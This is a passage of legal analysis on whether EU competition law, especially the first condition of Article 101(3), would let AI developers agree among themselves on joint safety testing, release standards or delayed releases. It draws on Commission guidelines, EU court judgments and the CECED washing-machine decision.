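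Even under the generous interpretation, AI developers would have to find a Treaty provision that pursues the prevention of catastrophes, and then meet the second condition, a fair share for consumers. The Commission defines consumers as the parties' customers and subsequent purchasers, and says the agreement must leave them no worse off overall. In principle, it also assesses the benefits within the market that the agreement restricts. An authority could therefore accept that averting a pandemic is progress and still reject the agreement because subscribers lost more than they gained.

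### Why the Commission narrowed the condition

Under the old system, the Commission could keep the test flexible because nobody else applied it. According to Brook, the Commission defended this monopoly in its annual report for 1993 by arguing that an exemption may require weighing different Treaty objectives, which only the Commission could do. In 1999 it proposed to let every national court and competition authority apply the exemption. It then had to worry that each would favour its own country's interests, and a purely economic test left them less room to do so.

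The Commission had practical reasons for sharing the work. In the White Paper, it reported that only 13% of its new cases between 1988 and 1998 were investigations it had started itself. Most of the others were notified agreements or complaints. The member states together had about 1,222 officials working on competition cases and the Commission had 153, though it warned that these figures were only indicative. Once firms no longer received a decision in advance, they also needed rules clear enough for them to apply on their own. A firm can estimate a cost saving from its own accounts, but it cannot work out in the same way how large a reduction in unemployment or pollution an authority would require in exchange for less competition.

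Another argument for the narrow reading is constitutional, and it is probably the strongest one against AI developers. Legislators can weigh innovation against public safety, hear from the people affected and lose their seats if they get it wrong, but a group of competing companies has no such mandate. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) states that the competition articles aim to protect competition on the market, and it leaves member states free to protect other legitimate interests through compatible national laws. In 2011, the French competition authority similarly said that government and parliament were better placed to promote other public policies.

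In the case of an agreed delay, the objection is that a handful of companies would decide how long everyone must wait for better medical research in return for a lower risk of disaster. The companies could answer that they already make this choice when they race, because they decide how much risk to impose on the public without consulting it. This is a good answer, but it supports legislation at least as well as it supports a private agreement.

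The Commission also rejects any argument that an agreement is justified because it ensures fair conditions of competition, since that is a task for the legislator. The collective action argument for AI safety can easily sound like this, because a developer that complains of losing business to less careful rivals is asking for fair conditions. It would do better to argue that the agreement makes a particular harm less likely, and to cite the race between developers only to explain why separate action would fail.

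### Why the Guidelines cannot settle the matter

However, the Commission concedes in the Guidelines that it cannot change the Treaty by publishing a notice. Article 101(3) refers to "economic progress" without defining it. Brook recounts that the drafters took the wording largely from French law and did not debate which benefits it covered.

Critics also pointed to a conflict with earlier practice. Claus-Dieter Ehlermann, the Commission's top competition official until 1995, commented on the White Paper that it would probably be an exaggeration to think non-economic considerations were now totally excluded. He thought such a view would hardly be compatible with the Treaty, the Court's judgments or the Commission's own decisions. Brook argues more generally that the Commission cannot use soft law (non-binding guidance) to set aside principles that the EU courts have established.

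Brook studied all the Commission's published Article 101 enforcement proceedings and counted 162 in which it granted an exemption before May 2004. The Commission accepted non-economic benefits twelve times in those proceedings, and the classification was unclear in six more instances. It therefore did apply the wide reading, but not often. Between May 2004 and 2017, firms relied on Article 101(3) in 45 proceedings, and the Commission accepted none of their claims. No firm in those 45 proceedings raised a benefit that Brook clearly classed as non-economic, so the Commission never had to defend its new, narrower position in a decision.

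The Commission said in the White Paper that its guidelines would become part of the rules national authorities must apply once it had followed them in individual decisions and the Court of Justice had upheld those decisions. Brook's data suggest that this process had not begun by 2017 for the exclusion of public benefits.

The narrow reading also failed to produce uniformity, its main justification. Brook compared five national authorities and found that the British and Hungarian ones followed the Commission. In a 2016 case about price collusion between modelling agencies, for example, the British authority refused to consider whether models' working conditions had improved, because only benefits to consumers could count. The Dutch authority continued to consider wider benefits, as did the French one until it became more cautious in 2009, while the German one took an intermediate position.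 A developer that operates across the EU therefore cannot treat the narrow reading as settled law, though it can still expect the Commission to apply that reading.

### Cheaper testing and safer models

Cheaper safety work fits the Guidelines easily, because developers that share a test save money much as firms that share a truck do. Hua and Belfield add that gains are most likely when the parties contribute different skills. A developer with strong biologists and another with strong security engineers would have a better claim than two developers with identical teams.

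Customers may benefit little from the saving, though. The Commission expects firms to pass on savings in variable costs, which rise with each unit sold, more readily than savings in fixed costs. A developer tests a model for biological dangers a limited number of times, however many people subscribe, so most of the cost is fixed. Shared testing can therefore meet the first condition without making subscriptions noticeably cheaper, which matters if the agreement also seriously restricts competition.

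A model that resists prompt injection better after joint testing is analogous to the safer tyre. The Commission accepted a similar benefit in *Asahi/Saint-Gobain* (1994), where it exempted a joint venture in car glass partly because the new glass would make drivers safer.

The release standard has a weaker claim to this benefit, because it gives buyers a safer model by making them wait for it. In the Commission's second tyre example, by contrast, an agreement brings a substantially safer tyre to market three years early and lets the manufacturers raise prices by 5%, and the Commission thinks buyers probably gain overall. The Commission requires a benefit that arrives late to be larger, to make up for what consumers lose in the meantime. The release standard could still pass if the fault is serious and the repair takes only weeks, but a long wait for protection against a danger that few subscribers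 face would be harder to defend.

### Recasting averted harm to people who buy nothing

Preventing harm to outsiders does not fit the Guidelines as it stands, because it is neither a lower cost nor a better product for a customer. Hua and Belfield mostly do not address this problem. They treat ethical and safety improvements as benefits that an authority can weigh against higher prices, and say that sharing safety information would meet the first condition because it should improve safety. They cite *Asahi/Saint-Gobain* for this, but the glass in that case protected drivers, who use the product.

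Hua and Belfield discuss developers who warn each other before publishing research. The warnings would make it harder for criminals and terrorists to misuse AI, so many of the people protected would be outsiders. Hua and Belfield suggest that this benefit could count as an improvement, but concede that the Guidelines "clearly support" the narrow reading, which is limited to economic efficiency. They do not say why that reading might be wrong. They doubt that the developers could prove the security gain even on a broader view.

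Developers who want the Commission to accept averted harm therefore have to describe it as a benefit the Commission already recognises, such as product quality. A model that refuses to help design a pathogen is arguably better, just as a tyre that does not collapse is better. Describing the benefit as quality may satisfy the first condition, but an authority would then count only its value to users and ignore most of the lives saved. That value may be small, because most subscribers would never have asked for help with a pathogen and some researchers would find the model less useful.

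Avoided liability is a more promising description, because liability makes harm to outsiders a cost for the developer. Hua and Belfield analyse OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence, and say such cooperation could reduce the cost of consumer harm or litigation resulting from a race. The same reasoning could extend to lawsuits by outsiders. If a developer expects to pay damages or insurance premiums because its model might cause a disaster, safer development lowers its costs. If an insurer reduced its premium after joint testing, the reduction would also be the kind of verifiable figure the Commission asks for.

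But this approach counts only the harm for which the developer would have to pay. It leaves out victims who cannot prove which model caused their loss, and any damage beyond what the developer and its insurers can afford. The botnet in Amodei's scenario would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which few companies could pay. The worse the catastrophe, the smaller the share of the harm that appears in the developer's expected costs, and none of it appears if no one survives to sue. The parties to an agreed delay would also be reducing their liability by offering customers less, and the Commission does not count savings that arise simply because firms reduce output.

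Developers could also argue that averting harm makes their service more reliable. Subscribers would lose access to the models if a botnet disabled the internet, or if a government shut down the whole industry after a disaster. The Commission accepts wider gains within the relevant market, such as lower costs across an industry, so an agreement that protects every developer's service might qualify. This benefit to customers is real, but it includes only the avoided loss of service and leaves out the other harms a disaster would cause.

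The last possible argument is that the customers and the public are largely the same people. The Commission's definition of consumers includes indirect users, so a bank's customers may count if the bank relies on an AI model. As more businesses use AI, the definition covers more people. The Commission also accepts benefits in a related market if they reach substantially the same group of consumers as the restriction harms. However, surviving an epidemic is not a benefit in any market, and the argument leaves out people who use no AI and people not yet born.

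A developer could combine these descriptions, but it would have to avoid counting the same loss more than once. If an AI-driven attack destroys a subscriber's files, the developer could count the damage three times in its claim, as poor product quality, a potential lawsuit and an interruption of service.

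## Testing the benefit against the judgments of the EU courts

The 2004 Guidelines do not bind the EU courts, so developers can argue that the Commission reads the first condition too narrowly, but they would have little case law to rely on. By Brook's count, the EU courts discussed the exemption in 96 proceedings between 1958 and 2017, and examined a clearly non-economic benefit in only nine. In about half of the 96, the judges did not make clear what kind of benefit they meant.

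Most of the older judgments also date from the years when only the Commission could grant an exemption. The courts gave it considerable discretion and intervened mainly when it had made an obvious mistake or explained its decision badly. A judgment upholding an exemption therefore shows that the Commission was allowed to count a benefit, but a firm that wants to insist on that benefit needs authority that it must be counted.

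### Objective advantages in Consten and Grundig

Grundig, a German maker of radios and televisions, appointed Consten as its only distributor in France and promised to keep other sellers of Grundig products out of the country. The firms argued that this protection let Consten plan its orders and offer guarantees and repairs. The Commission refused an exemption.

In *Consten and Grundig* (56/64 and 58/64, 1966), the Court of Justice held that the gains the parties generally get from an agreement are not enough to justify an exemption. The agreement must produce "appreciable objective advantages" that compensate for the harm to competition. The Court upheld the refusal to exempt the territorial protection.

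Averting a catastrophe meets the requirement that an advantage be "objective" more easily than most commercial benefits do, because it is clearly not a private advantage to the developers. The Court also did not limit the advantages to lower costs or better products. But the case concerned radios and after-sales service, so the Court had no reason to consider an advantage that falls mostly on people outside the market.

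### Employment in Metro and Remia

Supporters of the wide reading rely heavily on Metro v Commission. SABA, a television manufacturer, sold only through wholesalers and retailers it had approved. The wholesalers had to sign a cooperation agreement requiring them to order at least six months ahead and achieve a turnover that SABA considered adequate. Metro, a cash-and-carry wholesaler that kept its prices low by cutting services, did not meet SABA's terms and challenged the exemption the Commission had granted.

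The Court of Justice dismissed the challenge in *Metro v Commission* (1977). In paragraph 21, it said that the need for competition could be reconciled with "the safeguarding of objectives of a different nature". In paragraph 43, it found that the six-month supply forecasts helped to stabilise employment. This stabilising effect counted towards the exemption because it "improves the general conditions of production", especially when the market is weak.

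Brook overstates the role of employment by reading the judgment as holding that employment justified the exemption. The Court mentioned employment last, after finding that the agreement made supplies steadier, widened the choice of products and improved repairs under guarantee. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the exemption would have failed without the employment benefit. Still, the Commission had relied on economic benefits, so the Court seems to have raised employment when it did not need to.

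Paragraph 21 is also less sweeping in context. The Court's example of a different objective was the survival of specialist dealers alongside discounters, which it thought was in consumers' interests. Buyers value having different kinds of shop, so this example might fit even the narrow reading.

*Remia* (42/84, 1985) concerned the sale of a Dutch sauce business. The seller, Nutricia, promised not to compete with the business for ten years, but the Commission would accept only four. In paragraph 42, the Court repeated its statement about employment, which the trade-union database ETUCLEX quotes in *Remia BV v. Commission of the European Communities*. The Court then dismissed the firms' challenge, so the statement did not help them.

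In both judgments, the Court linked employment to production. On the narrow reading, jobs count only because a stable workforce helps a firm to produce efficiently. On the wide reading, the link hardly limits which benefits count, since a lawyer could describe almost any social benefit as an improvement in the general conditions of production. The Court did not ask for evidence that steadier employment had made SABA more efficient, which slightly favours the wide reading.

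### Regional jobs and public broadcasting

In 1992, the Commission exempted a joint venture between Ford and Volkswagen to develop and build a people carrier at a new factory in Portugal. Its main reasons were more efficient manufacturing and a technically better vehicle. In paragraph 36 of the *Ford/Volkswagen* decision, it added that the factory would create about 5,000 jobs directly and up to 10,000 indirectly, and would help reduce inequality between regions. As Brook recounts, the Commission said that these benefits could not justify an exemption by themselves, but it took them into account.

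In *Matra Hachette* (T-17/93, 1994), Matra, which built the rival Renault Espace, challenged the decision, arguing that the Commission had relied on considerations unrelated to the exemption. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) replied that the Commission had mentioned them only as an extra. The other grounds were enough to support the exemption, so the Court did not need to decide whether regional jobs could meet the first condition.

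*Métropole Télévision* (T-528/93, 1996) contains the clearest statement in favour of the wide reading. Members of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), most of them public broadcasters, jointly bought and shared the television rights to sports events. The Commission exempted this system and the EBU's membership rules, partly because the members had a public mission to provide varied programmes, including cultural and educational ones, for the whole population. M6, a French commercial channel that the EBU had repeatedly refused to admit, and other private broadcasters challenged the exemption.

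In paragraph 118, the Court of First Instance accepted that the Commission may rely on the public interest as part of "an overall assessment" when it grants an exemption. But it annulled this exemption because the Commission had not shown that the public interest required the members to have exclusive rights to sport. The Commission had also not checked whether the membership rules were clear and objective enough to apply to every applicant in the same way.

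Paragraph 118 helps AI developers because the Court did not tie the public interest to production, as it had tied employment in *Metro*. But the phrase "an overall assessment" suggests that the public interest is one consideration among several. The broadcasters also had public duties, while the developers have few beyond those in Article 55 of the AI Act.

### Sharing credit records

From 2006 the Court of Justice considered several benefits that resemble a safety claim more closely than jobs or sport do. One was avoiding bad debts. Competition Law Board's *Information Exchanges and the Consumer Interest* (2007) describes an electronic register through which Spanish banks shared the credit histories of potential borrowers. In *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006), a consumer association challenged the register, and a Spanish court asked the Court of Justice whether it broke the competition rules.

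The Court of Justice thought such a register might not restrict competition, since a bank that knows more about a borrower can make a better offer. If the register did restrict competition, the exemption might still apply, because the register could make credit more widely available and help prevent people from taking on too much debt. The Court left the final decision to the Spanish court.

The register works much like a joint testing agreement. Rivals share records of past failures, and the benefit is a lower risk of future losses for each of them. The banks did not have to name a borrower who would otherwise have defaulted. However, a bad loan mainly harms the bank and the borrower, who are both in the credit market, whereas an engineered disease would mostly harm people who had no dealings with the developer.

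The Court also said that the effect on consumers must be assessed for the group as a whole, even if some of them lose. Because of the register, banks would refuse some applicants or charge them more. By the same reasoning, a safety agreement does not fail merely because it makes the model less helpful to a virologist.

### Medicines that nobody had invented yet

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) claimed an uncertain future benefit. *GlaxoSmithKline Services v Commission* (2006), a Court of First Instance judgment, describes the sales conditions that GSK's Spanish subsidiary introduced for 82 medicines in 1998. Wholesalers paid no more than the Spanish state's maximum price for medicines they resold within the Spanish health system, and a higher price for those they exported. GSK argued that exports of cheap Spanish medicines, mainly to the United Kingdom, reduced the profits that funded its research.

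The Commission refused an exemption, and the Court of First Instance annulled the refusal. On appeal (C-501/06 P, 2009), the Court of Justice agreed that the Commission had not examined the claim properly. Crowell & Moring's *ECJ Confirms That GSK Distribution Arrangements Must Be Reassessed by Commission* explains that, in particular, the Commission had not investigated enough whether the sales conditions would increase the incentive to develop new drugs. The judges did not find that the conditions would do so, and sent the question back to the Commission.

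The GSK judgments are useful for developers. The 2004 Guidelines treat higher profits that pay for research as too indirect a benefit, but when GSK made a very similar argument, the courts would not let the Commission dismiss it without a proper investigation. Developers would rely on a comparable chain of events if they claimed that an agreed delay gives them time to build safeguards. They would still have to prove each link, including that they would spend the time on safeguards.

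The judgment also clarified how certain the benefit must be. A lawyer quoted by Out-Law, a legal news service, said the parties must show that efficiencies are more likely than not. If the developers define the gain as a lower risk, they must show that the agreement will probably reduce that risk appreciably.

If the developers' evidence is strong enough to call for an answer, the Commission has to give a convincing one. Otherwise a court may conclude that the developers have proved their case, as the European Court of Justice confirmed in *Superleague*. If the developers had produced serious evidence that their tests find dangerous faults, an authority could not simply reply that nobody knows how likely an AI disaster is.

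In GSK, the Court of First Instance said the prohibition aimed to protect consumer welfare. Competition Law Board, commenting on that judgment, asked whether the exemption must then protect some other interest. On appeal, the Court of Justice rejected the premise of that question, holding that the competition rules also protect the structure of the market and competition as such. The Commission therefore cannot derive the narrow reading simply from the goal of consumer welfare. But a court that values competition for its own sake may be even more reluctant to exempt an agreed delay.

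### Payment cards and benefits in another market

When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the customer's bank and usually passes the cost on to the shop. MasterCard set a default fee for the banks in its system. MasterCard and several banks argued that the fee helped the system to work and expand, and so benefited both shops and cardholders.

The Court of Justice rejected the appeal in *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014). Competition Bulletin (2014), a legal blog, explains that the Court considered only the advantages of the fee, not those of the card system in general. In a statement on the judgment, the European Commission emphasised that gains to cardholders could not make up for the fee's disadvantages to shops.

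The Court was willing to consider advantages to cardholders, who were in a separate but connected market. But it held that such advantages could not by themselves compensate for the harm if the firms had shown no appreciable objective advantage in the market where competition suffered. This applied especially where the two markets had different consumers. Competition Policy International (2014) describes the general approach as balancing benefits and harms "market by market".

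This is probably the most damaging judgment for AI developers. Cardholders at least use the same payment system as shops. People who never buy an AI product are further from the market for AI models than cardholders were from the market for providing card payment services to shops, and avoiding an epidemic is not an advantage in any market connected with the AI model market.

An earlier judgment, *Compagnie générale maritime* (T-86/95, 2002), offers some help. The Court of First Instance said that an authority could consider benefits in other markets, and even benefits to any service whose quality or efficiency the agreement might improve. Hospital care is arguably such a service if the agreement prevents a destructive botnet from disrupting it. After *MasterCard*, though, the developers would first need to prove an advantage for their own customers.

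If joint testing or the release standard gives buyers a safer model, the developers could try to add the safety of outsiders to a benefit that already counts. This would be harder with an agreed delay, which gives buyers much less benefit.

Because the Court focused on the fee itself, developers who agree both to test models together and to delay new ones cannot use the benefits of testing to justify the delay. They would have to show how much the delay reduces the risk once joint testing is in place.

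### The language of efficiency in Superleague

In *Superleague*, FIFA and UEFA said that their rules kept football competitions open and merit-based and helped redistribute money within the sport. The European Court of Justice described the first condition as a requirement to achieve "efficiency gains". It said that the associations still had to show that their aims, however laudable, led to "genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains".

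This wording favours the narrow reading, because the Court now uses the Commission's vocabulary. But the Court also said that an agreement achieves efficiency gains "by contributing" to one of the improvements listed in the Treaty, so "efficiency gains" may be only a convenient name for all of those improvements. The Court did not say that solidarity within football could never count, and it left the Spanish court to examine the evidence. The kind of benefit probably mattered little to the result, because the Court found that the rules allowed FIFA and UEFA to prevent all competition, which rules out an exemption under the fourth condition.

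The phrase "appreciable objective advantages" also appears in *Superleague*, but it dates from *Consten and Grundig*, so its use does not show that the Court has changed its position. The Court did not overrule the employment judgments either. It cited *Remia* twice on other points and did not mention employment.

Two parts of the judgment make it harder to claim reduced catastrophic risk as a benefit. The Court said that the advantages must arise in the "sector(s) or market(s) concerned", which is difficult to reconcile with a benefit for the whole population. "Sector" may be slightly wider than "market", but surviving a pandemic is not an advantage that arises in the AI sector either.

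The other difficulty is that the gains must be "quantifiable". The Court appears to be stricter about qualitative gains than the Commission is in the 2004 Guidelines, although it did not specify a method or a degree of precision. A reasonable interpretation is that developers may use estimates and ranges, provided that others can check them. Arguing that the end of civilisation is too grave to quantify would not be enough.

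Developers can draw some support from another passage, where the Court said that the assessment may have to consider the sector's particular characteristics if they would decide the outcome. The race between AI developers could be one of these characteristics.

### How far the wide reading goes

The best argument for the wide reading is that the EU courts have never confined the first condition to economic efficiency. In his article *Article 81 EC and Public Policy* (2002), Giorgio Monti made an early case for reading Article 101 in light of other European policies. Christopher Townley developed the case in a 2009 book with the same title, arguing that public policy goals are relevant under Article 101 and that decision-makers should weigh them openly.

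Brook supports this view with judgments from after 2004, in which the courts upheld older exemptions based partly on benefits to sport and the environment. In *Laurent Piau* (T-193/02, 2005), for example, the Court of First Instance accepted that FIFA could require players' agents to hold a licence, because the requirement raised professional standards. Like the release standard, the licence requirement keeps out suppliers or products that fail a test. But the licence protected players who were the agents' own clients.

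Brook also points to *Football Association Premier League* (2011), about licences that stopped pubs from using cheaper foreign decoder cards to show English football. The Court of Justice decided that the restriction could not be justified under the rules on free movement of services, and referred back to that analysis when it considered Article 101(3). Since free movement law accepts public-interest justifications, Brook infers that Article 101(3) does too. The inference is fairly weak because the Court rejected both defences, so it did not have to decide whether a justification accepted under free movement law would also succeed under Article 101(3).

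Supporters of the narrow reading can reply that the courts have said very little in favour of public benefits. The Court of Justice tied employment to the conditions of production. The Court of First Instance treated the jobs in Portugal as an extra and annulled the exemption for public broadcasting. Okeoghene Odudu, a competition lawyer at Cambridge, argued in *The Boundaries of EC Competition Law* (2006) that Article 101 should be concerned only with economic efficiency. The competition scholar Wolf Sauter is less categorical. According to *Agreements That Mitigate Climate Change and the Prohibition of Anticompetitive Agreements*, a student thesis, he considers the supporting case law limited but thinks it treated other policy goals as valid concerns to balance against competition.

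The reply shows that public benefits have rarely decided a case, but it does not show that they are irrelevant. Most commercial agreements save money or improve a product, so firms have little reason to rely on public benefits alone, and the courts have had few chances to consider such a claim. None of the main judgments clearly upheld an exemption on a public benefit alone. Sauter's position seems closest to what the courts have done. A public benefit can strengthen a claim that also has an economic basis, but whether it can support a claim on its own remains open.

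### The closest judgment to averted catastrophe

The wording of *Métropole Télévision* comes closest to covering this benefit, since preventing mass deaths is plainly in the public interest. *Metro* is more useful because it comes from the higher court and connects a social benefit to the text of the Treaty. A developer could argue that if steady employment in television manufacturing improves the general conditions of production, preventing the collapse of the internet does too. Few factories can operate through a severe epidemic or without working computer networks. A judge who accepted this argument could treat averting a catastrophe as an improvement in production without accepting the wide reading in full.

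The argument is a good one, but the comparison with *Metro* is limited in two ways. The supply forecasts steadied production of the televisions that the agreement covered, whereas an AI safety agreement would mainly protect other firms' production of other things. SABA's customers also received regular supplies and a wider choice, which the Court treated as their fair share of the benefit, so they did not need the employment benefit as compensation.

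The second difference matters most for an agreed delay, which offers customers little in return for what they lose. Developers would be asking a court to accept that a social benefit makes up for that loss, which the social benefit in *Metro* did not have to do.

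## Using CECED and the 2023 sustainability rules by analogy

No EU judgment clearly rests an exemption on a public benefit alone. The Commission came closer than the courts in January 2000, when it allowed Europe's washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models. Its 2023 sustainability rules address the same kind of agreement. AI developers could argue that a dangerous model resembles a wasteful washing machine because both can harm people who never bought them.

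### The washing-machine agreement

The European Committee of Domestic Equipment Manufacturers (CECED, from its French initials) notified the agreement to the Commission in October 1997. The participating manufacturers, including Bosch-Siemens, Electrolux, Miele and Whirlpool, together held about 90% of the market in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Their share rose to 95% after others joined.

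An EU label already graded washing machines from A to G by the electricity they used per kilogram of laundry. The parties promised to stop making or importing grades E, F and G after 1997 and grade D after 1999, except for some types, such as very small machines. They also aimed for an average of 0.24 kilowatt-hours per kilogram across their production by the end of 2000. An independent notary collected each firm's sales figures and released only the totals. EESC (2004), a record from the EU's Economic and Social Committee, names PricewaterhouseCoopers as the notary and dates the Commission's decision to 24 January 2000.

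In *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), usually cited as *CECED*, the European Commission first found that the agreement restricted competition by object. (The year in the title appears to be a misprint.) Energy use was one of the features on which manufacturers competed, and the agreement assured each of them that the others would no longer offer the lower grades. Of the 2,730 models on the market in 1995, 1,718 would disappear, though grades D to G made up only 10–11% of sales in 1997. Bringing a machine up to grade C added €6.30 to €60 to its production cost, an increase of up to 11.5% of the average selling price.

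This part of the decision is a problem for the release standard, which would otherwise more naturally be treated as a restriction by effect. If an authority followed *CECED* on this point, the developers could not rely on *Wouters* and would depend entirely on the exemption. But the Commission has since softened its position, and in 2023 it discussed an almost identical washing-machine agreement in terms of its likely negative effects.

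### How the Commission counted the benefits

The agreement aimed to make new machines use at least 15–20% less electricity than 1994 models. CECED estimated that by 2015 this would save 7.5 terawatt-hours a year, about a fifth of the electricity EU washing machines used in 1995. The Commission compared this with what the market would have achieved without an agreement. At the pace of improvement between 1978 and 1994, a 20% gain would have taken eight years, rather than the four planned under the agreement.

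For the first condition, the Commission reasoned that a machine that uses less electricity is technically more efficient, and that machines that provide the same service with less indirect pollution are also economically more efficient. AI developers could make the same argument. A model that answers the same questions with a lower risk to outsiders provides the same service at a lower total cost to society, even if the subscriber's bill does not change.

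The Commission also put a money value on the pollution. The last column below multiplies its figures.

| Pollutant | Expected reduction by 2010 | Value per tonne avoided | Implied value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 3.5 million tonnes | €41–61 | €144–214 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 17,000 tonnes | €4,000–7,000 | €68–119 million |
| Nitrous oxide | 6,000 tonnes | €3,000–5,000 | €18–30 million |

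The Commission concluded that, on what it called reasonable assumptions, the benefits to society were more than seven times the increase in what buyers paid for their machines. It did not publish how it calculated this ratio from the values per tonne. It then added, most importantly for AI developers, that these benefits would give users a fair share even if individual buyers gained nothing.

### What the buyers' savings do to the precedent

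Buyers still gained, because lower electricity bills repaid the higher price within 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on how often they washed and what they paid for electricity, and a machine lasted twelve years on average. The agreement would therefore probably have satisfied the first two conditions on the narrow reading, and the Commission did not need the sentence about society. The same weakness affects *Metro*, where the Court mentioned employment after already finding ordinary commercial benefits.

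*CECED* is still a better precedent than *Metro* in one respect. The Commission estimated the tonnes, priced them and listed the ratio of costs to benefits among its reasons for finding that the first two conditions were met, rather than mentioning the public benefit only in passing. Agence Europe's *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000) accordingly reported that the exemption was granted "in the name of environmental principles". According to European Sources Online, the Commission later closed its files on similar agreements for dishwashers and water heaters after concluding that the energy savings and environmental benefits outweighed the restrictions.

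The sentence about society can also be read in two ways. It may mean that a large enough benefit to the public makes up for the lack of any benefit to buyers, or that buyers receive their fair share as members of the public, since they breathe the same air as everyone else. An agreement to prevent an AI catastrophe would have a strong case under the first reading, because it would protect an enormous number of people. Under the second, only the customers' own part of that protection would count.

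### How unusual CECED was

Brook treats *CECED* as a prominent example of a non-economic benefit. For each case that mentioned the exemption, Brook recorded which benefits came up and whether they justified the agreement, and found that non-economic benefits rarely did.

Brook sorted the benefits into three classes. Direct economic benefits are lower costs or better products for users of the product. Indirect economic benefits are similar gains in another market. Non-economic benefits have no direct connection with the product's characteristics, and include culture, financial stability, and environmental gains that buyers do not value. Brook gave the example of papermakers who combine their production and adopt greener methods. Cheaper paper is a direct benefit. If journals then become cheaper and gain readers, their advertisers receive an indirect benefit. The trees saved are a non-economic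 benefit.

An averted AI catastrophe would mostly belong in the non-economic class. The most similar benefit in that class is financial stability, which people value mainly for preventing crises. Brook warns that the classes form a scale of remoteness without sharp borders, and coded doubtful cases separately. The data are also limited to the reasons that authorities and courts wrote down.

Before May 2004, firms raised clearly non-economic benefits with the Commission in 30 proceedings. The Commission accepted them in twelve, ten of which date from 1988 or later. So *CECED* came near the end of the period when the Commission accepted such benefits most often, before successful claims of any kind stopped in 2004.

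The national figures are more surprising, given that some authorities continued to favour the wide reading. Between May 2004 and 2017, firms raised clearly non-economic benefits in 30 proceedings before the five authorities in Brook's study. The authorities found that an agreement met the conditions of the exemption in about twenty cases. Brook did not class the benefit as clearly non-economic in any of them, though three were unclear. For example, when energy companies planned to jointly close old coal-fired power plants, the Dutch authority decided that the cleaner air did not justify the harm to competition. That agreement resembles an agreed delay, because firms would have protected the public by jointly withdrawing something they sold.

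Germany's competition authority rejected most public-policy arguments but was more lenient when firms were carrying out a state scheme. It accepted coordinated tenders for collecting packaging waste, which a German ordinance required without specifying how the firms should coordinate. A release standard that supplied the details of a duty in the AI Act would have a similar advantage, at least in Germany.

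Authorities may have considered the public interest even though no claims have succeeded. Since 2004 they have been able to choose their cases, and they have concentrated on the most harmful agreements. In December 2016 the Dutch authority said it would not act against sustainability arrangements with broad social support. In *Priority-Setting as a Double-Edged Sword*, Brook uses about 1,700 enforcement actions to question the common view that the 2004 reform removed public policy from enforcement. Brook's later book covers more than 3,100 cases, including national court judgments, according to the review *Non-Competition Interests in EU Antitrust Law*.

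An authority could thus protect a joint testing agreement by not challenging it, but later firms would then have no decision to cite.

### A broader idea of efficiency in 2023

Chapter 9 of the Horizontal Guidelines covers agreements between competitors that pursue a sustainability objective. The European Commission starts from the concept of a negative externality, a harm to others that producers and consumers do not sufficiently take into account. It regards public policy and regulation as the main remedy, but accepts that agreements between firms can address whatever harm remains. The race between AI developers fits the description of a negative externality well, if the developers are right about it, because subscribers get a better model sooner while much of the risk falls on other people.

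Under the first condition, the Commission looks for "objective efficiencies, understood in broad terms". Its examples include better products, less polluting technologies, more resilient infrastructure and fewer disruptions to supply chains. The gain must be concrete and verifiable, and the parties must substantiate it.

One of the examples departs noticeably from the narrow reading. If the claimed efficiency is less contaminated water, the Commission wants the parties to explain how the agreement achieves this and estimate the reduction, but it does not ask them to show that cleaner water makes the product cheaper or better. Reducing harm to outsiders can apparently be an efficiency in itself, so the release standard could meet the first condition without the developers having to describe averted deaths as a feature of the product.

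The Commission has not formally abandoned its earlier position. It still refers readers to the 2004 Guidelines for details, and it connects sustainability benefits to the use of particular ingredients, technologies and production processes. Safeguards and testing methods are technologies in this sense. An agreed delay involves no particular technology unless the developers also commit to specific safety work, so the broader wording supports it much less.

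### Whether an averted AI catastrophe is a sustainability benefit

Developers have another reason to want the sustainability label. Constantin writes that the EU's only "soft safe harbour" for competitors' standards covers sustainability. This is slightly too strong, because the Commission also describes ordinary technical standards that generally do not restrict competition. But those standards must be voluntary, whereas a sustainability standard can still qualify if it binds the firms that sign it.

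The Commission considers appreciable harm to competition unlikely if a standard meets the safe harbour's six conditions. The procedure must be open and transparent, outsiders must remain free to ignore the standard, and participants must be free to exceed it. Participants may exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires, and outsiders must be able to adopt the standard later. Finally, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined market share must not exceed 20%. A release standard could satisfy the first five conditions. The leading developers' combined share would probably exceed 20%, so they would have to show that holding back a failing model does not significantly reduce quality. An agreement that limits the parties' output cannot count as a sustainability standard, which is a further obstacle to an agreed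 delay.

Whether AI safety qualifies depends on the Commission's loose definition of sustainable development: society's ability to use the resources available today without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their needs. An AI catastrophe could compromise that ability, but not by exhausting a resource, so AI safety fits a literal reading of the definition poorly.

However, the Commission's examples go beyond the literal definition. They include human rights, a living income, resilient infrastructure, healthy food and animal welfare, and the list ends with "etc." Animal welfare has little to do with leaving enough resources for later generations, so the Commission evidently did not intend the definition to exclude everything outside its literal wording.

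Developers could argue that their agreement falls under the human rights heading, since a catastrophe would kill people. But the chapter's examples concern child labour and supply-chain workers' wages, where a firm can identify the victims and the conduct that harms them. If any reduction in the risk of death upheld human rights, an agreement on safer car tyres would also be a sustainability agreement. An authority would probably want a limit, and developers could offer one by confining their claim to dangers that threaten very large numbers of people.

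Resilient infrastructure is a better match for the botnet that Amodei describes. The Commission refers here to the United Nations' sustainable development goals, which include a target of reliable and resilient infrastructure that supports economic development and human well-being. The internet is clearly infrastructure, but resilience normally means the ability to withstand a shock, and a release standard is meant to prevent one. The developers' case would be stronger if they also had to report the weaknesses they find in testing to network operators, who could then repair them.

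An engineered epidemic has no obvious connection with infrastructure, but it would fall under the UN goals' target on early warning and risk reduction for national and global health risks. No such target covers loss of human control over an AI system, so including that risk would depend on the Commission's list being non-exhaustive.

The developers could therefore argue that the definition covers some catastrophes. The argument is reasonable for cyberattacks and epidemics but weaker for loss of control. An authority could answer that the Commission wrote the chapter to support the European Green Deal, its climate and environment programme, and that applying it to AI safety stretches it too far.

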